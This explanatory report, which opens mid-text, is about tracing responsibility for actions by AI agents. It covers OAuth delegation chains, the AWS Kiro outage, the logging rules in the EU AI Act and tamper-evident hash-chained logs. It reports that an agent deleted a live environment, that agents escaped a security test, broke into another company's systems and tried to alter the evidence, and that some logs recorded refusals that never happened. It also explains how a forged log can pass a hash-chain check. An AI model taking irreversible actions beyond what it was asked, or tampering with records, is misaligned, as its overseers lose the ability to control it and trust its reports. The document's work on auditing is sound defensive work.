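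Another option is to ask the person for approval when the agent is about to do something sensitive. A standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication lets the authorization server send the request to the person's phone while the agent waits or does other work. Auth0's logs can show that the request started, was pending, and ended in approval, refusal or expiry. Auth0 advises attaching a job identifier to the request, because an approval can otherwise be hard to match with the action that followed.

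*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) proposes combining evidence of consent with delegation through several agents. This would suit Ana's case, where two agents separated her words from the deletion.

### A record of the rules that applied

Neither a delegated token nor Ana's signature would show Ben's part in the deletion. In *SARC* (state, action space, reward and constraints), Besanson (2026) proposes an attribution record that also covers the rules governing each action. The company declares the source of each constraint, such as a spending limit, along with what it tests, where in the agent's work a program checks it and what should happen if the check fails.

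An auditor should then be able to see, for every recorded action, which constraints applied, where the program evaluated them, what the outcome was and how the system responded. When several agents work together, the record forms a tree, much like a trace, which preserves attribution as work passes between them. Besanson wants to prevent "attribution dilution", in which each handoff makes it harder to tell who was behind an action.

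For Ana's deletion, this record should include the approval check on database commands and show that the command passed it. If the company had declared Ben's exception and its source as part of that constraint, the record could also lead to Ben.

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random starting points. When the rules were exact, no action that violated a hard constraint went through. The test measured enforcement, so it doesn't show whether investigators would find the responsible person faster. Besanson also warns that a rule that misses harmful actions produces a system that is "auditable against the wrong specification". Under Ben's rule, a perfect record would show that the deletion complied with the company's settings.

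### When part of the chain is missing

RFC 8693 lets a token hold a chain of actors, but it has no rules for preserving or checking the chain through several exchanges. If one server in the middle leaves out the coordinator, the database receives a token that identifies only Ana and the subagent. That token would look the same as one for a job in which the subagent had worked directly for Ana.

Even a chain that looks complete must be taken partly on trust. McGuinness notes that a server may copy earlier actors into a new token without authenticating them itself. The proposal would at least make the entries clearer by adding a type, such as "ai_agent", and the organisation or system whose records give the actor's identifier its meaning.

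*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger evidence. The authorization server would give each job an identifier that stays the same through every exchange, like a trace identifier inside a signed token. Investigators rely on the server's account of the chain in the simpler versions of the scheme. The "verified" versions add a cumulative record that ties the steps together and a proof of each step signed by the actor that took it, though these proofs help only if somebody keeps them.

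The proposal also includes an optional receipt in which the next agent confirms that it has accepted responsibility for a step. This would partly solve the problem with Ana's trace, which couldn't show whether the file agent had taken over from the coordinator. A receipt from the file agent would be good evidence that it had accepted the work, though it wouldn't establish that the coordinator had lost the power to cancel it. Without a receipt, an agent that received a token and did nothing further wouldn't appear in the chain, because Prasad and colleagues add an actor only when it acts towards another service.

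None of this protects the content of the request. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can misuse the data it passes on even when the chain is intact. For example, the coordinator could garble Ana's instruction, and every signature would still be valid.

*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different field, "delegation_chain", for much the same purpose. If companies adopt different schemes, investigators may be able to follow the chain within each company but lose track of it where work passes from one company to another.

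### Jobs that outlast the permission

Tokens usually expire, but an agent's job may run for days. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them. Suppose Ana realises at 15:41:30 that her request was too vague and withdraws the coordinator's permission. The subagent may already hold its own token, valid until 16:00, and the database could still accept it at 15:42. Her withdrawal takes effect in time only if the company's systems pass it on to the database or the server that checks the token.

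South describes a standard for broadcasting such security events between services, but calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of agents. Some tokens let an agent create a more limited copy for another agent without contacting the server, which makes the copies harder to revoke. South suggests limiting how many operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. A limit of one deletion wouldn't have saved Ana's table, but it could have prevented a second deletion.

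The opposite problem arises when a job legitimately continues after the first token expires. An authorization server can issue a refresh token, which lets the agent obtain new access tokens while the user is away. If the subagent had waited until midnight to delete the table, it could have used a token issued a minute earlier that still identified Ana as the subject. An investigator might think she had authorised something at 23:59, even though she had gone home at five. To prevent this mistake, the company needs to log the original grant and each renewal, with their times. Prasad and colleagues include an exchange that renews a token while preserving the job's identifier and chain.

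### Standards and the privacy of the user

Most of these proposals are individual drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. The version from Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December 2026, and McGuinness's had an expiry date of 1 November. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is further along. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and will develop it, but it isn't yet a standard.

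Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth working group held a series of meetings in September to examine whether its older assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. A later IETF meeting in San Francisco had a session on agents' delegation and traceability. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, draws on the discussions there to ask what, if anything, a service needs to know about a subagent.

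Flanagan's main worry is that a chain that helps investigators could also help companies track people. An agent might look for a flight that suits its user's medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. If every service received the same identifier for that person and the purpose of the request, the services could combine their records into a detailed profile.

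A service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. RFC 8693 allows tokens with an anonymous or pseudonymous user, and some of the versions that Prasad and colleagues propose reveal only the current actor to a service. The airline could then log a pseudonym and the agent's identity, while the authorization server kept the link to the person. After an incident, investigators would have to get that link from the server's operator. The operator would therefore need to keep it at least as long as the airline keeps its log.

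## An AWS outage with two accounts of its cause

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down while an engineer was using Kiro, an AWS coding agent. Kiro normally has the same permissions as the engineer using it, much as Ana's subagent worked under her login. The Financial Times later reported that the agent had decided to delete part of a working system, while Amazon blamed an engineer's access settings. Both accounts can be true, because Kiro could have chosen the deletion and the access settings could have allowed it.

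### What happened in December

According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the servers, settings and data that a program runs on). Customers then could not use a system for 13 hours.

In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon acknowledged an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases were unaffected, and Amazon says no customer asked about the interruption. In another Reuters story, Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh report that a spokesperson said the region was in mainland China.

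Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. The figure of 13 hours comes from the newspaper's sources. The exact date isn't public, and the AI Incident Database's entry *インシデント 1442* (2026) uses 15 December as an approximation.

Amazon's reply also doesn't mention whether Kiro deleted anything, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a column reposted on longform.social, reports that AWS confirmed the deletion, but it quotes no confirmation and later complains that the company left the point out. Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) names the AWS service it says Kiro used to replace the environment, but gives no source. Outsiders can say only that Amazon hasn't denied the deletion.

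The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, which The Decoder links to another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore disputes only which part of the company had the outage.

### The two accounts side by side

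The table compares the claims of the Financial Times's sources, as reported by GeekWire and Futurism, with Amazon's. Amazon's claims come from its published reply and from statements in The Stack and CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
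|---|---|---|
| The action | Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment | No statement on whether Kiro deleted anything |
| Permissions | The tool had an operator's permissions | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | Engineers let the agent work "without intervention", and no second person had to approve | Kiro asks for authorization by default, and users configure what it can do |
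| Cause | Engineers gave an agent too much freedom, with foreseeable results | User error, with AI tools involved only by coincidence |

In both accounts, an engineer's permissions were broad enough to let a change break a live service. The accounts differ mostly in which fact they call the cause, which is a smaller disagreement than the public argument suggests.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon is right about the permissions, because with a narrow enough role, AWS would have refused the deletion whoever or whatever had requested it. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that in this case an agent did. If the newspaper's sources are right, either a narrower role or a different choice by Kiro would have prevented the outage.

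Amazon's comparison works less well for explaining who chose the deletion. An ordinary script deletes an environment because somebody wrote a command to delete it, so an investigator can find the person who made that choice. According to the newspaper, engineers gave Kiro an issue to resolve and the agent chose deletion as the solution. The newspaper's account answers one of the five questions about Ana's table, who chose the action, while Amazon's is mainly about another, who could have stopped it.

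The agent's involvement also probably wasn't a coincidence. An AWS spokesperson told the column's author that "the human was confused by what privileges that they had" and had thought they were narrower. An engineer who believes they can't delete an environment will rarely try, but an agent may try and succeed. The engineer may have given Kiro more freedom because they thought it couldn't do much damage, though AWS hasn't said so.

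The phrase "user error" can also cover two mistakes by different people. Someone gave the role too many permissions, and an engineer used it without knowing what it allowed. The first person could be an administrator who had never used Kiro and, like Ben, did not know what an agent would later do with the setting.

### The records that would settle it

AWS's statement that Kiro asks for authorization by default doesn't show what setting was active that day. At least three versions of events fit what AWS has disclosed:

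1. Someone had already allowed Kiro to act without asking, and nobody saw its plan.
2. Kiro asked a vague question, such as whether to clean up the environment, and the engineer said yes.
3. Kiro asked plainly whether to delete the environment, and the engineer said yes, perhaps expecting AWS to refuse the command.

The first version best fits the account of a senior AWS employee, who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The columnist thinks the second is more likely, but offers no evidence of what Kiro asked. According to the column, the spokesperson blamed the engineer's misunderstanding of their privileges rather than "the approved system request". That phrase suggests somebody approved something, which would count against the first version, but it is weak evidence because it is the columnist's paraphrase. AWS refused to clarify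 what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had replied.

These records would show which version is true and who made the mistake with the permissions:

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the session and what they asked for | Whether the request could reasonably include a deletion | AWS mentions "an engineer", without a name or the request |
| The approval setting and who chose it | Whether Kiro had to ask first | Only the product's default |
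| What Kiro proposed | Whether a reader would have understood that it meant deletion | A short phrase from anonymous sources |
| Whether anyone saw the proposal, and their answer | Whether a person had a real chance to refuse | No direct evidence |
| Whose permissions Kiro used, and who had granted them | Who made the role too broad | That the engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Whether a second person had to approve | Whether the engineer skipped a check or there was none to skip | Anonymous sources say there was no such requirement, contrary to usual practice |

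If the log showed whether approval came from a person's "yes" or from a setting, investigators could tell the first version from the other two. To tell the second from the third, they would also need the words on the engineer's screen. A log of the command Kiro ran wouldn't be enough, because an agent can ask a vague question and then run a very specific command.

Amazon probably has many of these records. It wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. This isn't unusual, since The Stack found that AWS publishes a full post-mortem only about once a year, and this was a small outage. But Amazon made the agent, ran the service, employed the engineer and controls the evidence, so outsiders have to trust its explanation of "user error".

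The Financial Times's account is also hard to check, because it relied on four people whose names it didn't publish, and readers can't tell whether any of them had seen the session's log. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had steered employees towards Kiro and away from rival products, which annoyed engineers who preferred them. An employee with that grievance might be quick to blame the agent, although this doesn't make the account false.

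### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a more general problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its maker. People blame the operator because the operator is closest to the failure, even if they had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447.

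Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, similarly accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect Kiro. He can't recall AWS ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage. Amazon has a motive to protect Kiro, since it sells the tool to customers. The engineer may not have felt free to avoid using it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and was tracking progress.

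The obvious reply is that people who configure and authorise a system have real control over it. Unlike the pilots of flight 447, who couldn't redesign their displays in the few minutes they had, an engineer about to start Kiro can check the role, leave the approval questions on and ask a colleague to look at the plan. If the engineer chooses not to, holding them partly responsible isn't scapegoating, even if the agent later takes an action they would never have chosen.

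But this reply applies to more people than the engineer. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not". LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) also treats broad permissions combined with little oversight as the main danger. Engineers don't usually set their own permissions and oversight alone. Someone at AWS granted the role, and someone decided that one person could change a live service without peer review.

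If Kiro asked plainly and the engineer agreed, Amazon's explanation of "user error" is mostly fair. Elish's argument fits best if Kiro asked a vague question, because the engineer could have refused but lacked the information to see why they should. If Kiro never asked, the engineer may have had control when choosing the setting but almost none when the deletion ran. And if the spokesperson is right, the engineer misunderstood what the role allowed when they chose that setting.

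Amazon's decision to blame the user doesn't prove Elish right, since the company would presumably say the same if the engineer really had been careless. But Amazon's own explanation weakens its conclusion, because a person who misunderstood the permissions had less control than "user error" suggests, and whoever made the role too broad had more. In the Tesla case, a jury could divide the fault between driver and manufacturer, whereas Amazon's account of "user error" and "not AI" assigns no fault to the agent's design.

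### What Amazon changed, and the later dispute

Amazon says it has added numerous safeguards, but in its public reply it names only mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who approves an engineer's access also may never see the individual actions Kiro later proposes. The rule should still create a useful record, because a second person will have agreed to the access and investigators can ask what that person knew.

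In March 2026 Amazon had a similar dispute over its shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

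In that incident, the AI tool gave the advice and a person acted on it, the reverse of the roles reported in December. A log of executed commands would show only the engineer. To trace where the idea came from, investigators would need the tool's answer and the wiki page as it stood that day. Amazon again cited user error, but this time added that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

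Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The denial is consistent with the peer review it announced in February, which applies to production access whether or not anyone uses AI.

Coverage of these incidents mentioned the December event again but did not include the missing records. Fortune (2026) repeated the claim that engineers had let Kiro make changes and Amazon's response that this was user error. The AI Incident Database entry, created in April, also gives both accounts.

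Fortune reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. They may have been correcting a hasty guess or removing an embarrassing finding. An incident review with a version history showing who made each change and why would let an investigator tell which.

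## The EU AI Act's logging duty and logs that reveal tampering

Outsiders couldn't check Amazon's explanation of the December outage because Amazon held the records. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to keep logs of certain AI systems for at least six months. But it lets the companies decide most of what the logs contain, and its articles on logging don't mention tampering. Engineers can design logs that reveal later changes, and a proposal from August 2026 does this for AI agents.

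### Which systems need a log, and from when

The logging duty covers "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or recognising people from a distance by their faces. AI that works as a safety component in products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. An agent that tidies a customer database would almost certainly fall outside both groups, so the Act wouldn't have required a log of Ana's deletion.

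The rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the introduction in the Council's copy of the law (European Union, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), the exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A private company could therefore buy a hiring system in 2029 and have no logging duty if the maker first sold that model in 2027 and hasn't redesigned it. Makers update AI agents so often that few agents are likely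 to stay exempt for long, but it may be hard to decide whether swapping one language model for another is a significant design change.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | Whose duty | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its life |
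| Article 14 | Provider | People can monitor the system, override its output and stop it |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

### What the log must contain

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must be able to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and monitoring its operation in use. The article doesn't list fields for most systems, and it doesn't mention tool calls, delegation between agents or standing approvals. The 2026 amendments changed the article's dates but not its wording, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows.

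Suppose Ana's company also uses agents to screen job applications. A coordinating agent passes the applications to a subagent, which decides to reject everyone without a degree, and a recruiter approves the resulting shortlist. A log with the time of each run, the applications, the scores and the software version might well satisfy Article 12. But it wouldn't show that the subagent had invented the rule about degrees, or that the recruiter had approved the list.

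*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the website of the ICML machine learning conference, argues that such a log would not be enough to comply, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and the way people exercise oversight rather than from a single bad output. This is reasonable, since it's hard to monitor a hiring system without knowing who approved its shortlists. But a provider could reply that lawmakers would have mentioned approvals in Article 12 if they had wanted them in every log. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

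Leaving the log fields unspecified lets the same article cover both medical devices and hiring software. UN Regulation 157 could list exact events because it covers one kind of driving system.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It doesn't have to show how long they took or what they saw. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for purposes such as policing or border control.

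The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. But Article 14 doesn't require a record of any of this. A provider could build a working stop button that leaves no log entry when someone presses it, unless Article 12's general wording covers that event.

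### How long companies must keep it

According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers nearly the same duty and also requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An investigator should therefore be able to find out who was assigned to oversee the system, even if the log doesn't show whether they did so.

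Both retention duties cover only logs that the system generates automatically and the company controls. If a vendor stores the hiring system's logs, the deployer may have no duty to keep them. A settings file that someone edits by hand, like the one containing Ben's rule, may not count as a log that the system generates.

Technical standards could fill these gaps. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Whoever writes the logging standard will therefore decide much of what companies record. Lawmakers gave the delayed availability of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European draft that covers logging is prEN 18229-1, and the international document is ISO/IEC 24970. A company that logs its agents today has to choose its own fields or use someone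 else's proposal.

### The Agent Audit Trail proposal

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single log format for all AI agents. It is an individual IETF draft, not an adopted standard. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The "Standards Track" label at the top refers to the status the author hopes it will reach.

Every entry must have 12 fields. The last column shows how the entry for Ana's deleted table might look.

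| Field | What it records | Value for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| record_id | The entry's own identifier | A random identifier |
| timestamp | When the event happened | 15:42:01 |
| agent_id | Which agent acted | The database subagent |
| agent_version | The version of its software | 2.1.0 |
| session_id | The session the entry belongs to | A random identifier |
| action_type | The kind of event | tool_call |
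| action_detail | Particulars that depend on the kind of event | The tool's name and a hash of the command |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | success |
| trust_level | How well others have verified the agent's identity | L0 |
| record_phase | Whether the program wrote the entry before, during or after the action | post_execution |
| parent_record_id | The identifier of the previous entry | The previous entry's identifier |
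| prev_hash | A hash of the previous entry | 64 characters |

The draft has seven action types. A "tool_call" is a request to a tool and a "tool_response" is the reply. A "decision" is a choice the agent makes by itself, a "delegation" passes work to another agent, and an "escalation" passes a matter to a person or a system with more authority. An "error" records a fault, and "lifecycle" covers events such as starting, pausing or changing the configuration.

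The "delegation" type improves on OpenTelemetry's conventions, which have no handoff span. It identifies the agent that receives the work and can list limits on what that agent may do. But it has no field for whether the first agent can still cancel the work, so it wouldn't show whether Ana's coordinator had given up control to the file agent.

Trust levels run from L0 to L4. An agent at L0 has no verified identity. Ana's subagent would be at this level because it used her login. At L1 the agent vouches for itself with its own cryptographic key, and at L2 an authority has signed its identity. At L3 the agent and the other party have verified each other, and L4 adds continuous monitoring and a check that nobody has revoked the agent's identity. In its comparison with the AI Act, the draft treats these levels as a record of how autonomously the agent operated, which is misleading because an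 agent with a fully verified identity can still delete a table without asking anyone.

### Where people appear in it

None of the 12 mandatory fields is for a person. An optional field, "human_override", applies when someone intervenes in an action. It holds an identifier for that person, their reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. In the trade where Marta redirected S7's order, that last item would have preserved S7's original choice of venue.

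The draft has no action type for a person's approval. Suppose the subagent had asked Ana whether to delete the table. An "escalation" entry would show that it had asked, and "human_override" could record a refusal, but neither is meant for a "yes". A company could use "human_override" for approvals too, although nothing was overridden, but an investigator would then have to know that the company used it that way.

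A "decision" entry has an optional part that identifies the policy behind the decision, and Ben's rule could appear there. A "lifecycle" entry could also record the configuration change on the day he made it. Neither entry requires his name.

Sharif's draft handles the timing of approvals better. Developers who had built software on the first version pointed out that a log written after an action can't prove that a check came before it. Version 01 therefore added "record_phase". In a high-risk system, the program would have to write one entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a deletion, and another with the result. "Success" means permission in the first entry and a completed action in the second, so anyone counting successful actions has to filter by phase.

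To protect privacy, the entries contain hashes instead of prompts, commands or reasoning. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and an investigator can use it to check whether a given text is the original. The log would contain only a hash of the coordinator's paraphrase of Ana's request, so the company would have to keep the words elsewhere. Hashes also protect privacy less than the draft suggests. Nobody can calculate a text from its hash, but anyone can guess a short, predictable command such as "DROP TABLE customers_old", hash it and see whether the codes match.

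Companies shouldn't rely on the draft's checklist for the AI Act. It still gives August 2026 as the date the Act fully applies. It also treats the minimum log contents for biometric systems as applying to every high-risk system, and wrongly states that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

The draft uses a hash function called SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even one letter gives a very different one. No one knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same code.

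In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

```
prev_hash(N) = SHA-256( entry N−1 )
```

The first entry has no predecessor, so its "prev_hash" is empty. The program puts each entry in a standard format before hashing it, because even an extra space would change the hash.

A shortened log of Ana's case might have three entries:

1. The coordinator delegates the database work to the subagent.
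2. Ben's rule allows the deletion.
3. The subagent deletes "customers_old".

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "Ana allows the deletion". The table uses invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

| | Original log | Entry 2 altered | Entry 3 also recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Previous hash stored in entry 2 | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
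| Hash of entry 2 | 93ab | 2f68 | 2f68 |
| Previous hash stored in entry 3 | 93ab | 93ab | 2f68 |
| Hash of entry 3 | e05d | e05d | b714 |

To check the log, an investigator calculates the hash of entry 1 and finds that it matches the code stored in entry 2. The investigator then hashes the altered entry 2 and gets 2f68, but entry 3 contains 93ab, so the log has changed since the program wrote entry 3. The same check would catch someone who removed entry 2, inserted a new entry before entry 3 or swapped the order of the entries.

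An investigator who finds the mismatch knows not to trust that part of the log and to look for another copy. The mismatch doesn't show who made the change or what entry 2 used to contain.

### What the chain misses

The last column of the table shows how to defeat the check. Whoever altered entry 2 also puts its new hash into entry 3, so every stored hash matches. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, e05d, could then tell that the log had changed. A longer log would hardly slow the forger, since recalculating 10,000 entries would take about a second at the speeds given in Sharif's draft.

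Digital signatures make forgery harder, because the forger would also need the secret key that signed the entries. They are optional in the draft, and they don't help if the forger already has the key, as the agent or the company running it might.

The end of a chain is the easiest part to change. No later entry contains the hash of entry 3, so someone could edit or delete it without causing a mismatch. Sharif's draft also starts a new chain for every session, so deleting an entire session leaves the other chains intact. If a coordinator in another session had delegated work to the deleted session, the coordinator's "delegation" entry would still point to it. But if someone deleted all of Ana's job, including its subagents' sessions, the remaining chains would all pass the check.

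A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the subagent deleted a second table through a connection that the logging program didn't monitor, the chain would be intact but wouldn't include the deletion. It can't detect an entry that was false from the start, either. Claude Code's older logs contained refusals that nobody had made, and a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged.

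Another difficulty is that privacy law sometimes lets people demand that a company erase data about them. The draft proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so the rest of the chain still passes the check. The tombstone shows that an entry existed, what type it was and why someone deleted it. But a company could remove an embarrassing entry and give privacy as the reason. Requiring two people to approve every tombstone would make that harder.

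### Keeping the record out of the agents' reach

A company's staff and its AI agents may have both the access and the motive to rewrite a log. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that independent investigators found attempts to alter the evidence, and concludes that records of what agents did should not depend only on files in an environment the agents can influence.

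One precaution is to have a separate program, such as a gateway, write the log. Sharif's draft recommends this from L2 upwards but lets agents at L0 and L1, whose identity is least certain, write their own entries. The draft also assumes that a separate recorder has no reason to leave anything out, but a company that runs both the agent and the recorder might have one.

Another precaution is anchoring, which means storing a hash with someone outside the company's control. If Ana's company had sent e05d to an outside service at 15:43, the forger's version would fail the check, because its final hash is b714. The service would receive only the hash, not the table. The hash would also work as a receipt, like the confirmation left in McGee's car.

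Brömme proposes a blockchain for this, a shared public record that no single party can easily change, but accepts that a trusted timestamping service or a public append-only log could also work. Sharif's draft suggests that a compliance team or outside auditor keep a second copy that nobody can edit, and that a program compare the two copies every hour or day. For most companies, an auditor or timestamping service would probably be enough, as long as whoever could rewrite the log can't also replace the hash.

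An anchored hash proves that an entry existed no later than the time of anchoring. If the company had anchored the entry for Ben's rule on the day he wrote it, nobody could claim after the deletion that someone had just written and backdated it. But if a company anchors its logs only at midnight, someone has more than eight hours to alter the record of what happened at 15:42.

The same method can show that an approval came before an action, if the program waits for the timestamp before acting. Sharif's draft estimates that a request to a timestamping service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. Nobody would notice that delay before a deletion, but it would be too long for an agent that takes a thousand actions a second. For busy systems, Brömme suggests combining many hashes into one and anchoring only the combined hash, in a way that still lets an investigator check each entry. Approvals, permission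 changes and calls to outside tools might need anchoring immediately, while routine messages could wait for the next batch.

Brömme illustrates the design with a security team. One agent finds a suspicious setting in a cloud system, a second recommends a fix, a human analyst approves it, a third agent carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The company anchors hashes of six items:

- the original finding
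- the handover between the first two agents
- the recommendation and the policy that applied
- the analyst's approval
- the exact command that the third agent sent
- the final state of the system

If someone later edits a transcript, its hash no longer matches. An investigator can also compare the approved fix with the command that ran, which would show whether the agent made the change the analyst approved.

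The order of events is harder to prove. The approval and the command have the same anchoring time if they went into the same batch, and a blockchain may add separate entries out of order. Brömme therefore wants a separate program to number the events and link them by hash before anchoring. That program becomes the weak point, because an attacker who controlled it could discard the real command and anchor a harmless one in its place.

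The paper presents this only as a scenario, with no working system and no test of its speed or security. Brömme leaves the design's overhead and the danger of a compromised logging program to future research. A convincing test would give attackers control of different parts of the system in turn, including the program that numbers the events, and measure how many of their changes an outside investigator could find.

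## What the cases share, and a log design drawn from them

Protecting a log from tampering helps only if the log contains the facts an investigator needs. The table compares what eight schemes record about control.

| Scheme | What it records about control | Does it give a reason for each transition? | Who holds the record | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Autopilot, control law and each pilot's stick, all the time | No | Accident investigators, after a crash | What the right-hand display showed |
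| Regulation 157 (automated cars) | Each time the automation comes on, goes off or asks the driver to take over | Yes, for requests and switch-offs | Whoever has the car | How far and which way the driver steered |
| Tesla's crash data | Autopilot's status, the accelerator and the grip on the wheel | Not for the shutdown before McGee's crash | Tesla, with a copy in the car | Where the driver was looking |
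| EU trade reports | The person or algorithm behind the investment decision and behind its execution | No | The firm and its regulator | Overrides and approvals |
| Claude Code's log | Each decision to allow or refuse a tool call, and each change of mode | A trigger for most mode changes | The company using it | Which rule allowed a call |
| OpenTelemetry traces | Which agent called which | No | The company or its monitoring vendor | Whether the caller could still decide |
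| Delegated access tokens | The user and the agents acting for them | No | The authorization server, and any service that logs the token | What the user meant |
| Agent Audit Trail draft | Tool calls, decisions, handoffs and overrides | For overrides | The company, and ideally an auditor | A person's "yes" |

Two cases have no row in the table because Article 12 of the EU AI Act lets the provider decide most of what the log contains, and Amazon hasn't published its records of the Kiro outage.

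Among the schemes for trading and software, only Claude Code's log has a dedicated entry for a person's approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap across agent software, where records often omit or poorly represent approvals, retries and handoffs.

### Why a vehicle's log is not enough for agents

A handover in a car has only one possible recipient, and even McGee and Autopilot had only steering, speed and braking to divide.

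Ana's coordinating agent could start ten subagents at once, each deciding what to do with a different set of records. No one could then answer "Who was in control at 15:42?" without knowing which part of the job the question was about. Each log entry therefore has to name the piece of work it covers.

Agents can also pass on their authority. A subagent may start another subagent, and both may work under Ana's login. Companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026). That figure includes service accounts and access keys as well as agents.

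The paths can also merge. Suppose one subagent wrongly lists "customers_old" as unused, and another deletes every table on that list. Neither caused the loss alone. Nian and colleagues point out that an investigator of joint behaviour like this has to recover a network of linked agents, because a single chain of command would omit one of them.

Regulation 157's fixed list of reasons wouldn't work for agents either. Ben could create a new permission rule at any time, so an agent's log has to point to the rule itself.

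### Two kinds of record

The design below combines lessons from the nine cases. It isn't a standard, and nobody has built or tested it. It has a transition record for each change in who decides and an action record for each tool call that matters.

The transition record has these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The work or function that changes hands | McGee set the speed while Autopilot steered |
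| Old and new holder | Who or what decided before, and who or what decides now | A car's recorder needn't name a recipient, but an agent can hand work to any of several others |
| Trigger | The event that set off the change | Claude Code leaves the trigger blank for some mode changes |
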